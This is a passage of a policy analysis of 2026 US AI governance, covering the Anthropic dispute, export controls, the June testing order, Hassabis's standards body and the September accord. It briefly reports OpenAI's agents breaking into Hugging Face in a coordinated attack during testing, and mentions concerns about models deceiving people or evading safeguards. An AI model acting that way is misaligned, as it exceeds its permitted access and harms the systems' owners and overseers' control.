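Commerce first authorised release to selected trusted partners. It withdrew the controls completely on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). Lutnick cited an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models and said Anthropic no longer needed a licence, even for foreign users inside the United States (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had added safeguards by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced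 Mythos and Fable models*, and planned to restore access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

The word "now" suggests the new safeguards changed the government's assessment. But Commerce did not publish its evaluation, so outsiders can't tell how dangerous the models were in early June or how much safer they became.

OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 that month, at the government's request. This makes it unlikely that officials invented a danger in June just to hurt Anthropic, since they also wanted limits on a competitor with much better political connections. However, OpenAI could negotiate over a request, while Anthropic faced a legal order that covered its own staff. Timing may explain part of the difference, because customers already had Anthropic's models, while OpenAI could still release its model to fewer people. If Commerce had first asked Anthropic for a voluntary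 limit and the company had refused, that would explain much of the rest.

The June letter went further than Biden's reporting requirement, leading a company to withdraw two products within a day. The administration would have had no reason to send the letter if it were indifferent to the dangers of AI.

The letter also shows which dangers concerned the administration, since it restricted foreigners but not Americans, although an American criminal could use the same model for the same attack. Vance had expressed a similar view in Paris when he compared AI to a sword. Advocates had asked for testing before release under published standards, and for protection against misuse by anyone. Anthropic instead faced a secret assessment after release and a licence requirement that ended when one official decided that the risk had fallen.

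### Punishment, control of a product, or security

The disagreement with the Pentagon began as an ordinary contract dispute. Hegseth's rule applied to every AI supplier, and the private emails stayed polite for three months. In its April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the D.C. Circuit described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation. A buyer may insist on terms and go elsewhere if a supplier refuses them, as both Anthropic and Lin acknowledged.

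Trump and Hegseth then went further than an ordinary contract dispute would explain. The Pentagon could have let the contract lapse, but Trump banned Anthropic from agencies that have nothing to do with war, such as the housing finance regulator, and Hegseth tried to cut it off from every company that sells to the military. Neither measure would have given the Pentagon more control over Claude.

A wish to punish Anthropic explains the breadth of the ban much better, as well as the insults and the rush to publish a decision before anyone had written the reasons for it. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of the company. She thought the record plausibly showed that they would have quietly made a deal with it after punishing it in public. The D.C. Circuit's ruling is a serious counterargument, because two of its three judges looked at much the same events and rejected the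 retaliation claim. But they were largely asking whether Hegseth's stated concern was reasonable, and it could have been reasonable without being the reason he acted.

It is less clear that the government punished Anthropic for its safety positions. The evidence in Lin's ruling most strongly shows that officials were angry because the company had criticised them publicly. If Sam Altman described OpenAI's Pentagon deal accurately, the Pentagon accepted the same limits from a friendlier company. In an internal memorandum that leaked in March, Amodei told employees that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company had supported AI regulation, kept to its limits and not supported Trump. He was an interested party writing in anger, but the White House had been complaining about Anthropic's lobbying since 2025, so its support for regulation may well have played a part.

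Hegseth also associated Anthropic's contract terms with effective altruism, and treated that as a reason to distrust the company. A single insult is not enough to establish how much the association affected his decision.

The Pentagon's conduct fits poorly with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth wanted to keep using Anthropic's model for up to six months and had considered forcing the company to supply it. His under secretary tried to sign a new contract the day after the designation. The government also dropped its most alarming technical claim once Anthropic had answered it. A milder worry about refusals and unpredictability may have been sincere, and the D.C. Circuit thought it sufficient under FASCSA, but it does not explain the ban on civilian agencies' use of Anthropic's products.

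The June letter is different, and security is the best explanation for it. The measure matched the stated risk fairly closely, ended when Anthropic improved its safeguards, and coincided with a request to OpenAI. The secrecy makes this explanation less certain, and the earlier feud may have made officials quicker to use a legal order. But the measure ended quickly, which would be surprising if officials had wanted to punish Anthropic.

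### Relations afterwards

The government wanted Anthropic's technology again within weeks of banning it. In April the company offered its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work and briefed several agencies. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying the model, and the White House budget office worked on rules for other agencies to use it. The government did not explain to Lin why it would do such work with a company it considered an intolerable danger.

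Relations with Anthropic's people were less consistent, since the White House also pushed out Collin Burns in April. By September the company was on good enough terms with Trump to sign his voluntary accord, but the Pentagon kept defending the designation in court while still showing interest in Mythos, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

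### Anthropic's case and other advocates

Anthropic differs from most AI safety advocates, so its experience is a limited guide to theirs. It had a contract with the Pentagon, so the government could hurt it by cancelling orders. Hegseth could not have designated a non-profit that sells nothing a supply-chain risk, because it would not be part of a supply chain. Anthropic could also pay for two federal lawsuits at once.

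The dispute is also poor evidence that Anthropic lost access to decision-makers. Amodei discussed the limits with Hegseth in person, exchanged draft contract terms with an under secretary for three months, and met senior White House officials about seven weeks after the ban. Officials heard his argument, rejected it and penalised his company, which is arguably worse than refusing to consult it.

Such penalties may also affect people outside the dispute. In a brief to Lin, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. In October, 17 former national security officials who had served under presidents of both parties told the D.C. Circuit that no company could promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation. Both warnings are predictions, and most of the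 former officials MeriTalk names served Democratic presidents. A company that dropped a planned safeguard after February, or a researcher who declined to speak publicly, would be better evidence, but neither would have much reason to disclose that choice.

Anthropic's supporters in the Washington case came from well outside the safety movement. According to the court record that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduces, they included the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, technology trade associations, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians and 149 former judges. Dean Ball, the main drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan, also signed a brief for the company. These supporters shared a fear of what the government could do to a company that refused its terms, though most had no common view on whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

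## Insider accounts of the June 2026 order on model testing

Trump signed an order on pre-release testing of frontier models on 2 June 2026, twelve days after he cancelled a ceremony for an almost identical draft. Both texts are public, so the changes are easy to check, but the reasons for them are much harder to establish because most of the officials and executives who described the dispute to reporters did so anonymously.

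### Mythos and the spring negotiations

Anthropic's Mythos model, previewed in the spring, could find weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, hospitals and governments. An official told the Wall Street Journal it had been a "red flashing light" and described round-the-clock calls that went on for days, according to the report carried by Hindustan Times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared attacks on the banking system, which helps explain why a finance official led much of the response.

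The White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, called this an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and the British AI Security Institute, but officials examined its distribution less closely. The administration opposed licensing, yet it had started deciding who could use a product and had published no rules for doing so, which gave even opponents of regulation a reason to want an order that set some.

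Officials from several agencies negotiated the text, for weeks according to Kahn and for months according to the Journal. The Commerce Department wanted its testing unit, CAISI, to keep the lead, while the intelligence agencies wanted to take it over. The intelligence agencies had a reasonable case, because CAISI's experts may not have access to classified information about cyber attacks.

Trump's advisers also disagreed about how strict the system should be. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested reviewing models much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles responded on social media that the President was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". She later urged Trump to sign the order, so she evidently objected to licensing, not to testing.

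### The cancelled signing

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing in the Oval Office the next afternoon. It called the event off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying in, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, which he thought "could have been a blocker", and that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China (*Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, Insurance Journal, 2026).

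Politico published the most detailed insider account that evening, *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026). It relied mainly on a senior White House official and two other people. By their account, Sacks had helped review the order that week, and officials believed he supported it. On Wednesday night he began to worry that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory. On Thursday morning he called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it", the official said. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating and that reviews would slow them down and help China. He did not respond to Politico's request for comment.

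Semafor held Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg responsible alongside Sacks, and said they had found sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the Vice President's office. If so, some of Hassett's staff disagreed with the licensing system he had just suggested. The Washington Post also reported calls from all three men. Musk replied, "I still don't know what was in that executive order," and said Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reported that Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. Four of Politico's sources also cited scheduling, saying several chief executives could not come at such short notice.

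The call from Sacks is the best-supported part of the story. It fits his podcast comments that month, when he accepted that concerns about Mythos were legitimate but said pre-release approvals were "solving a problem that didn't really exist". He also accused "AI ideologues or doomers" of using the model to build a permanent bureaucracy in Washington. The Journal's September report again attributed the cancellation to Sacks and said Wiles had told others about his call. The evidence for the alleged calls with Musk and Zuckerberg is weaker, because it comes from unnamed people and neither side has confirmed them.

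Sacks had a fair point that companies can get used to waiting for a voluntary review and that a later president can make it compulsory, though that president could also write a compulsory order from scratch. The delay was a more immediate problem. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, conceded that 90 days was a real drawback in a fast race. They cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. But they argued that without an order, the government would keep getting access through private deals, which Dean Ball, who drafted the AI Action Plan, had called "opaque and essentially lawless".

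After the cancellation, reporters also described a divided White House. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) reports that two senior officials described three camps in the West Wing to Politico, one of which wanted light regulation to help the US compete with China. In the Journal's account, Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, often pushed for more scrutiny. Sacks, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, none of whom held a full-time government job, urged Trump to keep regulation light.

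### What Trump signed

According to the Journal, Wiles and Bessent had not expected the cancellation and were unhappy about it, and Trump signed a "slimmed-down version" at their urging. Fortune (2026) reported that he signed it without a ceremony.

Trump cut little from the draft order before signing it. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the whole draft, and the only important difference is the review period, which was up to 90 days in the draft and is up to 30 in the signed order. Three of Politico's sources said industry representatives had asked for 14. Trump also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials whom the agencies must consult about testing. The draft had named only the director of NIST, who works for the secretary.

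The draft already ruled out mandatory licensing, and Trump signed that clause unchanged. He shortened the wait but added nothing to address the fear Sacks had reportedly raised that a voluntary system could become compulsory.

The testing rules are in section 3 of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). They work as follows:

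- The agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which results make a model a "covered frontier model".
- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
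- The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

The order's 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public might have to wait considerably longer. Press reports often described it instead as a period before public release. A developer faces no penalty for not taking part, and the order gives officials no power to hold back a model that worries them.

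Trump put the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, in charge. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to produce the benchmark and a framework for voluntary submissions. They had to consult Wiles through Cairncross, as well as science adviser Michael Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Trump did not mention CAISI.

| | Biden's Order 14110 | Trump's Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
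| Developers' role | Had to report | May take part |
| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures and results of red-team tests | Access to the model |
| Which models | Those trained with more computation than a published threshold | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability |
| Agencies in charge | Commerce | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Dangers addressed | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and evasion of human control | Cyber attacks |
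| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Trump's threshold targets the danger more directly than Biden's, because a model trained with little computation may still be good at hacking. Biden's was easier to use, since a company could work out in advance whether its next model would exceed it. Access to a model is also more useful than a company's own test report, because officials can run tests the company didn't think of or preferred to avoid. But CAISI already had this kind of access under its voluntary agreements, so the main effect of the June order was to give security agencies the lead.

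In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Cameron (2026) saw a fundamental change from the earlier hands-off approach. The urgency did change, but the method changed less, because the AI Action Plan had already recommended voluntary evaluations in July 2025. The order is also narrower than the plan, which included biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. A model that could help design a pathogen or that deceived its operators would not be a covered frontier model unless it also did well on the cyber benchmark.

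The White House makes its own case in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's habit of working "hand-in-hand with American industry". This is a serious argument, because a company that trusts the officials may show them a model earlier and more frankly than one doing the minimum the law requires, and in June the government needed help quickly. But a voluntary system is limited by its most reluctant participant, and a company rushing to catch up with its competitors has the most to lose from a month's wait.

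Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, by contrast, called its voluntary status a "fiction" and expected officials to use it to gain more control over AI (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Thierer's worry seemed better founded ten days later, when Commerce imposed its export licence requirement on Anthropic. Nothing public suggests that Lutnick relied on the order for this, but WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, noted that the order's clause against licensing does not cover export controls and considered any covered frontier model a strong candidate for them. A developer who volunteers a model might therefore give the government grounds to restrict it.

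### What the agencies delivered

On 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been "complete by the deadline". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. But the White House wouldn't say what the framework contained or when anyone would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official did not mention the classified benchmark in the statement Axios quoted. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, had opened in July, twelve days after its deadline.

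The next day officials presented the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Those present agreed to it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. They could not scan or photograph the document, so they had to rely largely on memory afterwards, Axios reported. What outsiders know of its contents comes from what these people remembered:

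- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither term clearly.
- It leaves out open models.
- It limits which employees can use a model during the review, and requires secure storage and detailed logs of access.
- Officials from several agencies share the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, according to Axios. Testing near-final models makes the results more relevant to the product customers will get, but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

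Excluding open models is hard to justify on security grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall an open one once people have copied it, so testing before release is more valuable for open models. The exclusion makes more sense politically, because Sacks and much of the technology industry wanted to protect open-source AI.

Trump's order classified the benchmark but not the framework. The White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Some secrecy is sensible, since a description of how the government stores unreleased models could help a thief, but officials could still publish the rest. Some in the industry worried that companies outside the meeting would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels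 industry concerns* (2026). The officials also told the companies that attended that they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework.

In September Axios reported that the framework also had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, although OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before officials finished the text. Companies had sent back edits to an earlier draft, but the sources did not say whether the companies had asked for this omission.

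### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious system in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He based it on FINRA, a private body that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Leading AI companies would fund a similar body, and would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would test for cyber and biological threats, and for signs that AI agents deceive people or try to get round their safeguards. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

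This plan was much closer to what safety advocates wanted than the June order, though some still found it too weak. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the safety research non-profit LawZero, called for independent audits and a precise timetable for making it mandatory. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). FINRA's record gives some reason for doubt. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, although a consulting firm counted at least 13 that qualified. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, still thought the plan might be the best available under this administration.

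For a few weeks Hassabis's proposal for an AI watchdog seemed likely to succeed. He told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that the "noises" from the administration were "very positive" and that he hoped to have the body running by the end of the year. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a version that Bessent had helped develop. Three experts writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, were confident enough to title their advice *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Elham Tabassi had previously worked at the AI Safety Institute. Even Sacks said the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation.

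Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk then told Trump in separate conversations that they preferred the existing approach, according to the Journal's sources. They asked who would choose the body's members and feared it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set it up, which frustrated some of his staff.

Their objection deserves an answer, because a body funded by the leading companies could eventually decide whose models may be sold. Hassabis had tried to limit this danger by exempting models below the frontier and giving board seats to independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. The objectors also had their own interests. Meta and Musk's xAI compete with the companies the three were worried about, and Nvidia earns more when companies build AI faster.

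Musk's part in this is puzzling because in July he had publicly called the plan "a thoughtful framework overall" and a good basis for discussion. He may have changed his mind or disliked the White House's version, or the anonymous account may be wrong about him, as he said a similar one had been in May.

By mid-September the sceptics were ahead. Trump said the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". Vance said that so many companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like a Trojan horse, a suspicion he had voiced in Paris. Wiles, Bessent and others were still meeting almost daily to discuss possible safeguards.

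### Who gains from the leaks

In response to the Journal's report, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said the administration was committed to innovation, to national security and to "supporting the safe and successful deployment of the world's most advanced AI models". The statement was general enough that both Bessent and Sacks could have endorsed it, and it neither confirmed nor denied anything about the calls.

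The unnamed sources had reasons to talk. Politico's senior official blamed Sacks, which made the staff who had prepared the order look competent and betrayed, and made the cancellation look like an outsider's work instead of Trump's own judgement. Adding Musk and Zuckerberg suited anyone who wanted the opposition to look like billionaires protecting their businesses. The story about absent chief executives was less embarrassing for the White House and would have made the order easier to revive. In September, the people who described almost daily meetings presented Wiles and Bessent as responsible in a week when Trump was publicly rejecting their approach. An official who calls Mythos a red flashing light can explain why the administration changed course without conceding that Biden's officials had been right to want tests.

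The accounts may still be true, and some can be checked. Politico's sources said the draft allowed 90 days for reviews and gave the NSA the final say over which models it covered. The leaked text confirms both details. This makes the sources more credible about the phone call, though they were probably not on it. The number of newspapers that reported the call is weaker evidence than it seems, because several repeated Politico's account and others may have spoken to the same few officials.

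One quotation shows how unreliable insider accounts become when they are repeated. Frazier and Rozenshtein quoted an unnamed source as saying that the order was "just something doomers wanted". A week later Lennett wrote that Sacks had reportedly said it. Sacks does talk about doomers, so he may have. But it matters whether the phrase was his argument to the President or someone else's guess at what the President was thinking.

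### Who argued for testing

In all these accounts, the people who argued for testing inside the White House were government officials and company executives. The Journal reported that the team behind the May draft had consulted "a range of industry executives", and that officials held regular calls with Sam Altman and with executives at Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the draft. Anthropic's staff are safety advocates, so part of the movement was heard. Some White House aides were still learning about AI and asked people in the industry to explain how it worked. This gave the companies influence over what officials understood as well as what they decided.

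Non-profits appear in the same reports only as commentators. The day after the cancellation, the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release, and 87 per cent wanted it to be able to block dangerous ones. Michael Kleinman, the institute's head of US policy, told Fortune that the pressure for action would keep growing. In September his colleague Hamza Chaudhry told the Journal that the administration was "still trying to figure out where it will land". Neither claimed to have taken part in the talks. In August, Axios listed AI safety advocates among those still waiting to learn what was in the framework.

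Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had also lobbied the president. They signed a letter, organised by the conservative group Humans First, asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. The letter went further than the draft order, which required no approval. Trump signed the order about two weeks later, but none of the insider accounts credits the letter.

The advocates had promoted testing before release for years, but by 2026 the idea had other supporters too. Frazier and Rozenshtein compared the draft to a "kick the tires" period that Frazier and Ball had proposed in the online journal Lawfare. As with the AI Action Plan, officials could have adopted the idea without speaking to any safety organisations. They also had a tactical reason to keep their distance from them, because the order's opponents were already calling it a project of the "doomers".

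Reporters could have missed some consultation, since they are less likely to cover a non-profit's meeting with a mid-level Treasury official than a chief executive's call to the President. But the text of the order is consistent with the press reports. Trump told the agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", and the only other outsiders he mentioned in connection with testing were the trusted partners and "researchers", with whom agencies may share assessments "as appropriate". Hassabis's plan would have given independent experts seats on a board, and one objection that reached Trump was about who would fill them.

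## The September 2026 accord and the White House task force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page agreement on how the companies would control their own AI models. Two weeks earlier he had said that the only AI regulation the country needed was a good president. The accord is consistent with that, since it has no legal force, but in it the companies promised to watch for some of the dangers that safety advocates had been describing for years. Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force and told it to deal with public interest groups as well as the industry.

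### Calls for a slower pace

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in a coordinated attack in July. The attack made White House officials more afraid of models that nobody could control, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. That summer, technology employees asked the government in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to help pace AI development.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar case on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Some members of Congress also called for a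 coordinated slowdown.

Companies have a legal reason to want the government involved. Antitrust law prohibits many agreements among competitors to limit production, and a joint slowdown could look like one. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A company can slow down alone without that risk, but its competitors may then overtake it. OpenAI did so in late September, when safety concerns led it to drop plans to release a new model.

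### How Trump and Vance answered

Trump responded on Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. Besides his line about a "strong and smart president", he wrote on Truth Social that there was a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that it pleased only China. Hours later he phoned in to an event held by David Sacks's podcast, *All-In*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang took the call on stage and put him on speaker, and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

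He was treating people who oppose data centres and people who want stricter guardrails on AI as one group. Many opponents of data centres worry about electricity prices and have no opinion on whether a model might escape its operators' control. Neither group is small. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71 per cent wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

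Trump also dismissed the risks of AI as a hoax, a claim that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates rejected, according to RTTNews' *Trump Announces Task Force To Oversee AI Policy* (2026). Later in September he called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) described the White House and its allies as almost alone in wanting development to accelerate without government ground rules.

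Vance was more careful, telling reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier companies begging for regulation, and that it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse". As in his Paris speech, he reasoned that companies usually resist rules, so an industry leader who asks for them probably expects to gain. But he said that the administration had some concerns and wanted to regulate smartly. The Journal lists him among the officials worried about AI attacks on local water and power utilities.

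His suspicion is more plausible for a coordinated slowdown than it was for California's SB 53. If the leading companies all agree to develop their next models more slowly, they can spend less and keep their customers, while a smaller company that joins them loses its chance to catch up. The suspicion is less plausible for outside evaluation, because Anthropic accepted that burden without asking for a rule that would bind its competitors.

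At a Politico event that Wednesday, Sacks argued instead that product-liability law and anti-fraud measures were largely sufficient for now, and that companies were responsible for keeping control of their products. Liability works well when the victim can identify the company and the company can pay. A hacked business, for example, could sue OpenAI for its losses. But no AI company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, and a company that expects to survive only if nothing goes wrong may still take the risk. Safety advocates want testing before release for those cases.

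### What the companies signed

Trump hosted nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders for lunch on the day of the accord, five weeks before the midterm elections. House Speaker Mike Johnson had helped set up the meeting. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic and Musk for xAI. The White House later listed xAI as SpaceX.

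The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. It covers cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
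- **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This person or firm independently assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- **A committee of independent board members.** They receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The word "alignment" is a substantive change from earlier policy. Researchers use it for whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended, and it is central to advocates' fears about loss of control. The AI Action Plan had treated that problem as a matter for long-term research, and the June order on testing covered only cyber attacks. Applying the controls during training also makes sense after the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's agents attacked during a test, when a check made only just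 before release would have come too late.

The accord's structure resembles how public companies check their accounts. A finance department has internal controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm audits the result, and a board committee oversees everyone. But the accord has no equivalent of the common standards that financial auditors work to, the regulator that inspects their work, or the prison sentences that executives can face for certifying false accounts. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint the auditor or set a method of testing. The companies are to write standards themselves at regular meetings.

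An auditor who checks whether controls operate "as intended" may also miss the most important question, which is whether they are the right controls. If a company decided to test its model for help with known pathogens but not with new ones, the auditor could truthfully report that the tests ran as planned. The four commitments don't clearly give the auditor the job of criticising the plan itself. Amodei's proposal for evaluators embedded in the company could go further, depending on what the company lets them see.

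Biden's White House had reached a similar agreement with the industry in July 2023. The two differ mainly in what outsiders can examine and what the public learns.

| | Biden's commitments, July 2023 | Trump's accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | Seven companies, including Amazon and Microsoft | Six companies, without Amazon or Microsoft |
| What outside experts examine | The model, before release | The company's controls |
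| Stage of development | Mainly before release | Training and deployment |
| Reports to the public | On what models can and cannot do | No such duty in the four layers |
| Theft of unreleased models | Companies protect against it | Not among the four layers |
| The company's board | No role | An independent committee |
| Penalty for breaking a promise | None | None |

The accord provides stronger oversight within a company than Biden's version did. A board committee that knows about a serious problem can make the chief executive deal with it, and the directors would find it hard to claim later that nobody had told them. But Biden's version was more useful to safety non-profits, because they could read the published reports and compare companies.

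Crowell & Moring pointed out that the accord is unclear about who should follow it. The text refers to every company "training and deploying frontier models". Few companies train such models, but many deploy them in their own products, and nobody has said whether a bank with a chatbot, for example, needs a board committee for it.

### Moral and legal force

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The signatories acknowledged it "may make sense" over time to turn the measures into law, and said they would carry them out regardless. Mascellino (2026) describes the agreement as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

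The administration has a good case for starting this way. According to the Journal's sources, some officials had told AI executives that it was hard to build consensus when the industry was often divided and chief executives contacted Trump directly. Zuckerberg and Huang, who wanted light regulation, have now signed the same text as Amodei, who wanted a regulator. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step". Congress might have needed years to agree on as much. There is also no standard method for testing how AI agents behave, so a law passed in September could have forced companies to use a poor one.

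That last argument doesn't apply to every law, though. A law could require companies to report serious incidents without prescribing a testing method. It could also protect employees who report that their company is ignoring its own controls.

The accord may have some indirect legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, which might include a company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing involving AI. Enforcement would depend on someone discovering the deception, and the accord does not require the board committee to tell anyone outside the company what it learns.

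### The order of 29 September

The same day, Trump signed an executive order on terminology, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". He wrote that current systems do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and that the government's terms should reflect their "limitless opportunities". The order requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. They don't have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants.

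Trump also declared that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the terms "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in any applicable setting, but did not say which settings are applicable. The order applies the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence to the new term, so an agency's duties stay the same whichever name it uses.

Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress to enact. He was also to say whether it should extend or replace the current one, and which other laws would need amending. The definition could matter more than the new name, because a law that gives an agency powers over "artificial intelligence" might cover fewer systems if Congress adopted a definition limited to the most capable ones.

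The order does not address testing, incidents or risk. Hindustan Times attributes it to a wish to improve public opinion of the technology, but in a poll cited by Crowell & Moring, only 9 per cent of respondents preferred the term "super intelligence", while 53 per cent preferred "artificial intelligence".

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SIF) on 4 October. Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, less than three months after his Senate confirmation hearing. He also chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knows the system of audits that the accord resembles. Three other officials help him lead it:

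- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering;
- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management.

They report to Trump and Susie Wiles. Vance, Pete Hegseth, Scott Bessent and Sacks are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Anthropic had reason to be nervous about some of these people, since Michael had written the memorandum calling the company a security risk, Hegseth had signed the designation, and the personnel office had blocked Claude.

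The SIF has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the period began with Trump's announcement, or on 12 February if it began with the first meeting, on 15 October.

At that meeting the members divided up the work, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael's committee handles reporting and response, Kupor's handles critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's handles law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross lead a working group on carrying out the accord. Sacks co-chairs the President's science council and leads its study of risks. The study covers cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

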